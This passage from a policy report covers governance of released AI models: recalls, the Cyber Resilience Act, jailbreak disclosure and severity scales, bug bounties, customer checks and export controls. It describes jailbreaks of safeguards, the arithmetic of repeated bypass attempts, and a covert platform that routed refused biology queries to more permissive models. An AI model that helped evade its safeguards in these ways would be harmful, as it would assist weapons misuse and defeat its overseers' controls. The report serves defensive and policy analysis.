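The bill's future is uncertain. Trahan was reworking it in November and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The main dispute is over state laws. The July version would block state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, and Transformer reported criticism that it would block them before the federal rules were ready. Trahan's new outline would keep state laws stricter than the federal ones.

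A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A model that a company gives away might earn too little to be covered, even though its developer would be the least able to shut it down.

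### The cost to people who rely on a model

Any recall removes something useful. A driver whose dealer removes a Takata airbag without replacing it is safe from fragments but has less protection in a crash. Shutting down an AI model can break the products that other companies have built on it, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

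Withdrawing a model usually causes more disruption the longer it has been in use. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days. Most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, so the disruption in June is a poor guide to the effects of withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies had relied on for a year. Even so, Mythos 5's partners lost a tool for defending computer systems, and the first to regain access had waited two weeks.

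A good substitute makes it reasonable to withdraw a model on weaker evidence. In another invented example, a 19-day suspension costs users $10 million a day, or $190 million in total, and would prevent a $1 billion harm that has a 10% chance of happening. The expected benefit is $100 million, so the suspension is not worthwhile. If a substitute reduces the users' losses by three-quarters, the cost falls to $47.5 million and the suspension becomes worthwhile.

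An older model from the same developer is the easiest substitute to arrange, but it may have the same flaw. The developer could let customers with critical needs keep access through a list of approved accounts, but attackers might hijack those accounts. In another of the 2023 paper's hypothetical cases, the company cuts off even its approved customers for this reason.

EU consumer law normally entitles the owner of a recalled product to choose between at least two of three remedies (repair, replacement and refund). Article 93 gives no such right to people who use a recalled model, so any remedy depends mostly on their contracts.

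Recalling an open-weight model would burden the users who comply rather than those who misuse it. A hospital that obeyed the recall would lose its model, while someone using the same model for fraud could ignore the notice.

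## Finding and fixing flaws in AI safeguards after release

A developer that learns of a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards can often fix it while people keep using the model. Software companies have worked this way for decades. They expect to keep finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) and release updates to fix them. Vulnerability disclosure was mostly voluntary until the EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduced legal duties (Werry, Kerr-Shaw et al., *Get Ready*, 2026).

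### Security updates as a legal duty

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", a broad category of hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, most of the Act's duties apply from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026.

From December 2027, a manufacturer must set a support period for each new product. The period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. During that period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide free security updates. It must also give people an address for reporting flaws and have a policy on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and holds back the details until a fix is ready or an agreed time has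 passed.

Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

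The manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but it can delay this in exceptional cases. A delay can be sensible because a report on an unfixed flaw would help an attacker.

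The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that support free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. Authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* explains that stewards will use the same platform once their duties apply.

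### The public catalogue and its severity scores

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE runs with government funding, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number so that people trying to fix it know which flaw others are discussing. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Each entry describes the flaw and lists the affected versions, so administrators can check whether their computers need updating.

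The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic score for many flaws is the sum of one number for the harm and another for how easy the flaw is to exploit. Take a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a computer. If anyone on the internet can exploit it without a password or the victim's help, the score is

5.9 for harm + 3.9 for ease = 9.8.

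If the attacker has to be physically at the computer, the second number falls to 0.9 and the score to 6.8.

This basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much the affected computer matters. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that also accounts for whether attackers are using the flaw.

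### Whether the Act covers AI models

The Cyber Resilience Act has no separate category for general-purpose AI models, so its coverage depends on how a developer supplies the model. The Act covers phone and desktop apps as products with digital elements. If an app needs a hosted model to work and the app's maker is responsible for the model service, the Act treats that service as part of the product. A model that people reach only through a website is generally a service outside the Act.

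It is less clear whether the Act covers downloadable weights. It defines software as computer code, which clearly includes the program that runs a model but may not include the weights, since they are numbers that do nothing until a program runs them. The Act also exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially, but many open-weight models have licences too restrictive to qualify as open source.

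Even when the Act covers a product that contains a model, it fits some jailbreaks poorly. If an outsider tricks an email assistant into leaking its owner's messages, the outsider has exploited a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. But when a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon, the product's data and systems may be secure, and the danger is to other people. The definition of active exploitation also requires someone to use the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, so it doesn't cover a person who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer.

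The 24-hour deadline would probably not have applied to the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, even if the Act covered the model. Amazon researchers had found the bypass, and there was no public evidence that a malicious actor had used it.

### The repair of Fable 5

The Fable 5 bypass went through much the same steps as a software vulnerability, starting with a report. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security, Anthropic initially said that it had only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The two sides could not usefully debate the severity of the bypass until they had the same evidence.

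Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It also tried to reproduce the results on other models and found that weaker ones could do the same work. This check is important for a jailbreak because it shows whether the safeguard was blocking anything that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. A software company has no reason to check competitors' products for a flaw found in its own.

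To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Software updates that fix a faulty line of code rarely have this kind of side effect. Anthropic did not publish a rate, but even a low one matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 100,000 uses the technique, and that the classifier catches 99% of these but also blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests,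 or roughly 100 for every attack stopped.

Finally, Anthropic disclosed the flaw in a public post that described what the technique had achieved but not how to word the prompts.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The step that went worst was scoring, because developers and governments had no agreed scale. Anthropic proposed one when it brought Fable 5 back, and worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four criteria:

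1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
2. Breadth is how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

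In a July draft, Anthropic combined these four scores into five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores to get a minimum level. The assessor can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

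The draft uses Log4Shell to show that capability gain depends on which tools are available at the time. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because CVSS rates the flaw itself rather than what an attacker gains over the alternatives, which is what the jailbreak scale rates.

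The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores each of the four criteria from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

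A hypothetical jailbreak shows how the Forum's scores could change over time. A researcher finds a way to get a hosted model to do one kind of hacking task better than any public tool. The technique works on several targets, but finding it took weeks, and the researcher has to guide the model throughout. Someone else later publishes the technique with a program that automates it. A year after that, an open-weight model can do the same task without a jailbreak. The intermediate scores below are judgements.

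| Criterion | When only the researcher knows | After publication | After an open-weight model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Publication raises the sum from 5 to 9 although the model has not changed. In the last column the sum is still 7, but the rating falls to the lowest level because capability gain caps it. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful and should be dealt with through ordinary policies and security ratings.

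### Criticism of the scale

Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against what is already available has the same weakness as measuring the marginal risk of an open-weight release. If one developer's safeguards are poor, its model becomes part of the baseline, and jailbreaks of better-protected models with similar abilities look less serious.

CNAS suggests a different set of criteria. One of them, "depth", has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes between a jailbreak that works for one answer, one that lasts through a conversation and one that still works while an agent carries out a long task. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that can reach a company's live systems. A score for the technique alone does not reflect this difference, much as a basic CVSS score does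 not reflect which computer is at risk.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies controlling a scale that rates their own products. It would rather a body such as OWASP, a software-security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, controlled the scale. The article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, but the concern is reasonable because a developer has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the Fable 5 bypass was minor at most, but is wary of the company trying to set rules for the whole industry.

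Before Anthropic introduced its scale, 0DIN, which pays people for finding AI flaws, already used a CVSS-like score to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. If every company and regulator keeps its own scale, a "high" rating will mean little outside the organisation that gave it. The Anthropic and Forum scales also cover only hacking, so they can't be used to rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

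### Why repairs to safeguards are less certain

A programmer who finds a missing check in ordinary software can add it and run a test to show that the same attack no longer works. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. The model and its classifiers learned the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples, and they will misplace it for some wordings. More training shifts that boundary, which may block the reported wording but miss a close variant and block some harmless requests.

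In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. A developer can still make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, which may be enough to stop most attackers.

Because repairs don't work every time, the number of attempts matters. If a technique has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

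1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban an account after blocking its first few attempts. But an attacker with many accounts could get much closer to 100 attempts than a 99% block rate suggests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 results were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

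One developer's repair also doesn't protect other developers' models. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

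Those two models can still be broken. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has no competitive reason to play down its results. The test is good evidence that some developers have not adopted defences that others already use, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

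A repair to a hosted model reaches every user as soon as the developer installs it, so Anthropic did not have to wait for anyone to install the new classifier. This is a large advantage over ordinary software, because many people put off updates for months, and attackers can study an update to work out which flaw it fixes, then attack computers that don't have it yet.

Flaws are harder to fix in downloaded models than in ordinary software, because the people most likely to misuse a model have a reason to keep the old version. A duty to provide free updates, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, would mainly help users who want safeguards, such as a company that runs an open-weight model for its customers.

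Older models also stay in use after their developers release newer ones. Software makers announce when support will end, and users of an old version can still look up its flaws in the CVE catalogue. A developer can shut down an old hosted model, but may keep it running because customers have built products on it. It then has to test and repair the safeguards on every model it still offers. The Chinese developer Zhipu switched to an older Claude model when it gave up on Fable's cyber abilities, which shows why older models matter too.

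### Bug bounties and legal protection

Developers need outsiders to find jailbreaks before criminals do. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's assessment, which uses criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after it has fixed them. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

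Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension. Another possible reason is that details of a biological weapons jailbreak could be dangerous for longer, since a software update can't protect people from a biological weapon. This would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but not a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed.

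Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

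Researchers who search for jailbreaks may also risk legal trouble, because doing so usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules, but it may not apply to jailbreaks if the developer excludes them from its security programme. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to give forbidden answers counts as security research.

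Fear of liability may also discourage developers from acknowledging reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove that the developer was negligent. A duty to accept and answer reports, as the Cyber Resilience Act will require for ordinary vulnerabilities, would make it harder for developers to use ignorance as an excuse.

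### The American clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Section 2(d) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Secretary and other officials 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that choose to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't interfere with each other, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the updates.

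The clearinghouse in Section 2(d) is for flaws in software such as banking systems, including those that AI finds, rather than flaws in AI models' safeguards. The section doesn't mention jailbreaks. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it promised to take part in the clearinghouse. Faster software repairs would indirectly make some jailbreaks less dangerous, because an attacker who gets a model to find a flaw gains little if most organisations have already fixed it.

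Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a separate clearinghouse for jailbreaks. An independent organisation would check each report, score it against a published standard and warn every affected developer at once. The researcher who reported a jailbreak could publish it after a limited period, and the organisation would release statistics on how long each developer took to fix problems. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

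CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test variants of it on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Government agencies have access to classified information about attackers and could judge some dangers better than a non-profit. But researchers outside the United States might hesitate to send a working attack to an intelligence agency that could use it for its own purposes.

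Either organisation would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would attract thieves. Theft would be a larger problem than for a collection of software flaws, because an update can make a software flaw nearly worthless. But a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on another company's model, or on a downloaded copy whose safeguards nobody will update. The organisation could reduce the risk by storing as little as possible, for example by deleting harmful answers once it has confirmed a report.

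## Controls on buyers, exports and other inputs to misuse

A classifier on a hosted model receives little information beyond what the user types, so it has difficulty telling harmless projects from harmful ones when both need the same help. Sellers of dangerous chemicals have a similar problem, since they can't tell from a sack of fertiliser how it will be used. Chemical laws therefore also take into account the buyer, the intended use and the destination.

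### Sales of explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are chemicals that people use for ordinary purposes, such as farming, but could also use to make a bomb. Terrorists used homemade explosives to attack Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London's Parsons Green in 2017, and Lyon in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

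The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying, importing, possessing or using the most dangerous precursors above set strengths. The ban covers gifts as well as sales. Countries can make exceptions by issuing licences for up to three years. Before granting one, the authority considers whether the applicant needs the chemical and where they will store it, whether a safer product would do, and whether they have any criminal convictions in the EU. The seller must check the buyer's identity and licence at every sale and write the amount on the licence. Most EU countries have chosen a complete ban, but Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden are among those that issue licences.

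Business buyers don't need a licence, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's details and line of business, and the intended use, and then judge whether that use makes sense for the business. A fertiliser order in spring is plausible from a farm but would need an explanation from a photography studio. The seller can skip these questions if it asked them within the past year and the new order is similar. It must keep the answers for 18 months and show them to inspectors or police on request.

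Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions, and this duty covers more chemicals than the ban does. Warning signs include a buyer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale, but either way it must report the attempt to a national contact point within 24 hours of judging it suspicious. Businesses must also report significant thefts within 24 hours of discovering them.

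### What the precursor rules have achieved

An earlier regulation introduced bans and reporting in September 2014. The amount of these chemicals on sale to the public then fell, according to the European Union (2019), and the earlier rules helped reduce the threat, according to the recitals of Regulation 2019/1148. But all five attacks on the Commission's list happened after 2014, and EU lawmakers acknowledged in 2019 that the threat was still high and changing. The size of the benefit is unknown because nobody can count the people who gave up when a shop refused to serve them.

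National enforcement has been slow. The current rules took effect in February 2021, but in November 2025 the Commission still listed new national legislation as under development in Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania. Bulgaria's government has approved a bill that would name a contact point and set penalties, according to Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм*. The bill would also drop the special labels on products that contain precursors, because the labels might show would-be bombers what to buy.

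List-based controls can also push people towards chemicals not on the list. The clearest evidence comes from the EU's separate rules on drug precursors. Bąkowski (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, explains that listing substances one by one has run into problems as drug markets change. Traffickers can switch to "designer precursors", close relatives of the listed chemicals. In November 2026, two parliamentary committees backed a draft law that would ban designer precursors and make online marketplaces verify sellers' authorisations before publishing their listings, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

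### Chemical weapons and controls on end use

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any chemical for making one, counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has an amount that suits that purpose. The treaty also lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, each with its own trade rules.

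- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Members may transfer them only to each other, for purposes such as medical research, and normally have to announce each transfer 30 days ahead.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses. Members generally can't export them to non-members.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene. A non-member's government must certify the end use before it can import them.

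The Australia Group, an informal group of 42 countries and the EU, keeps longer lists that also cover germs, toxins and equipment. The group has no legal power, so each member applies the lists through its national export laws. Members also agree to consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused, because the buyer could otherwise try the next country.

No list of controlled goods is complete, so many countries add a catch-all control. Under the EU's rules on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if its government tells it that the item may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the government. American law has similar controls. The European Commission (2026) began evaluating the EU's rules in June.

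A catch-all control is useful only if the exporter or the government learns the true purpose. Anthropic's September report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to draft requests for European-made sensors, to be bought through a distributor in China. He claimed the sensors were for civilian biomedical work, but his internal briefings described the route as a way around European trade controls. Each request looked mundane on its own, which made the scheme hard for Anthropic to spot and would have made it equally hard for a supplier.

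Export controls also do not cover domestic purchases. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought chemicals inside Japan through companies it controlled. Some sellers break the rules. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of exporting chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences.

### Customer checks by AI developers

A developer that hosts its model sells access much as a chemical supplier sells precursors, and could carry out similar checks. Developers already do many of these checks, but mostly by choice. The last column of the table covers American and EU law.

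| Precursor seller's duty | Closest practice for hosted AI | Is it a legal duty for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous products from the public | Block some biology and hacking requests on public models | Partly: the EU requires providers to reduce systemic risk but not by any set method |
| Check identity | Check some customers, such as suspicious accounts | No general duty |
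| Ask about the intended use | Vetted access to the most dangerous abilities | No |
| Keep sales records for 18 months | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days | No general duty |
| Report suspicious customers within 24 hours | Ban accounts and tell authorities about some cases | No general duty |

American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but they have no equivalent duty to report a user who seems to be planning a biological weapon. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A customer's failed attempt to get help with a weapon would not normally count. Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require developers to disclose risks and incidents on an ongoing basis, though this would be broader than a duty to report customers.

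### Anthropic's disclosure on biological misuse

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that the company considered worrying, and it is the best public evidence of what voluntary checks can catch. Anthropic said it knew of no private company that had published such evidence before. It withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not claim that they intended harm.

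The first case began in May 2026, when Claude's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

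Anthropic found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from regions that Anthropic doesn't serve. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the platform's relays, and shared its findings with governments and other affected developers. The operator returned within days. The operator later set the platform to detect biology questions that Claude would refuse and send them to other companies' more permissive models, and used Claude to write much of the code.

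Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, where Anthropic could still observe the work. Anthropic estimates that these models mostly provided clerical help. The safeguards also displaced the platform, but its customers may have ended up with a good assistant that Anthropic couldn't observe.

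In the third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The classifier works much like a chemical list, since it blocks requests that resemble known dangers. Anthropic's investigation was closer to an end-use control. The investigators looked at the institution, the network connections and the other customers, which led them from one blocked request to an entire platform.

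Resellers weaken customer checks because the developer's customer isn't the person using the model. Precursor law partly solves this problem by giving each business in the supply chain duties towards its own buyers. A similar rule for AI would require cloud companies and other authorised resellers to check their customers. It wouldn't stop covert resellers, but it would cover legitimate partners like those through which the chikungunya platform's customers also reached Claude. Those partners had zero data retention, so nobody stored the conversations.

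Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Andy Weber, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, also called for restricting such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). He particularly wanted to keep them from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea.

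The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, so an identity check alone would not have settled those cases. Someone still has to decide which governments' laboratories to trust. Governments make that decision when they license chemical exports, and they have intelligence that a company lacks.

### False reports and privacy

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A duty to report them all would have put many innocent researchers in government files, and a mistaken report can do lasting damage to a scientist's career. Anthropic said that naming the scientists in its five cases could expose them to harm. CBS News covered the findings under the headline *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible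 biological weapons*, which would have alarmed any scientist named in the story.

False alarms also take up investigators' time. Imagine a service with 100 million conversations a day, whose monitoring flags one in 100,000. Investigators would have 1,000 cases a day, and if each took an hour, the service would need

1,000 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift = 125 investigators on duty every day.

If a company's reviewers checked 1,000 flagged cases a day and one in 1,000 were a real threat, they would find one threat a day and clear the other 999 cases. A company facing fines for missed reports might instead forward all 1,000 to the police, who would then have to sort them. The deadline for reporting suspicious precursor sales avoids some of this over-reporting because it starts when the seller considers a sale suspicious. An AI rule would have to specify whether the deadline starts with an automatic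 flag or only when a person judges the case suspicious.

Keeping records is also more intrusive for AI than for chemicals. A precursor seller records a name, a business and an intended use, while a chatbot's logs can contain a user's illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished research. A breach or a broad police request could expose all of these. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to detect misuse, and the chikungunya platform's use of zero data retention supports this, but a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want zero retention too. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records longer only for the abilities that could cause the most harm, and to require a court order before police can read conversations, except in emergencies.

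### The short-lived control on closed weights

Cremean (2026), a law review article, describes export controls as federal rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Biden administration first used them to control model weights in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the American export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling those would have achieved little.

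On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule's control on model weights therefore provides no evidence about how well such controls work. It would have covered deliberate transfers, such as copying weights to a foreign data centre. The licence requirement would not have stopped thieves, although the rule's security conditions for overseas storage might have made theft harder.

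### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on a different power, the American version of a catch-all control. It lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, examines it.

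The letter required a licence to send the models abroad or to release them to foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The export regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether Anthropic releases a model when it lets someone use it.

The government's case begins with the fact that export controls have long covered intangible technology. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer describes a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability that the controls exist to govern. If officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they could reasonably stop access first and settle the technical argument later. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce is likely to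 add that access amounts to release because a foreign company could use distillation to copy the model's abilities from its answers.

On the opposing reading, access to a model is not a release, because a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, potential access to technology is a release only if it reveals the technology, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. Distillation also takes much effort, so it is hard to see why it should make access a release.

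The opposing reading seems stronger for ordinary users, but not for foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights, because they do receive the technology. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a middle position: a particular answer could be an export if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would fit the usual meaning of "release" much better, but the letter targeted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

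The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted nearly all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that law does not settle whether access counts as an export. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

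Identity checks are now mostly voluntary, but a ruling for the government would in practice require them of anyone offering a controlled model. A ruling against it would leave Commerce with weak powers over hosted models unless Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act.

### Why published weights largely escape

American export regulations generally don't apply to software that its owner has released to the public without restrictions. The exclusion protects the free exchange of information, including scientific publications. It also reflects a practical limit, because foreign users can download a file from a public website without going through an exporter.

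The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion might also protect Fable 5, since so many people used it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that using a model reveals nothing about it. If users never received the model, Anthropic had not disseminated it widely. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better, because its users have the file.

Congress could narrow the exclusion, at least for weights not yet published. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, ending open access as people now understand it, and would do little about domestic misuse. American controls would also do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model from China.

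In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are suppliers or steps that misuse has to pass through and where a government can enforce a legal obligation.

| Chokepoint | What has to pass through it | Who would bear the duty | What slips past |
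|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Training frontier models and running very large ones | Chip makers and exporters | Small models, smuggled chips, rented computing |
| Cloud hosting | Large jobs by people without their own hardware | Cloud companies | Private hardware, foreign clouds, false identities |
| Model distribution | Most casual downloads | Platforms such as Hugging Face | Private copies, foreign sites |
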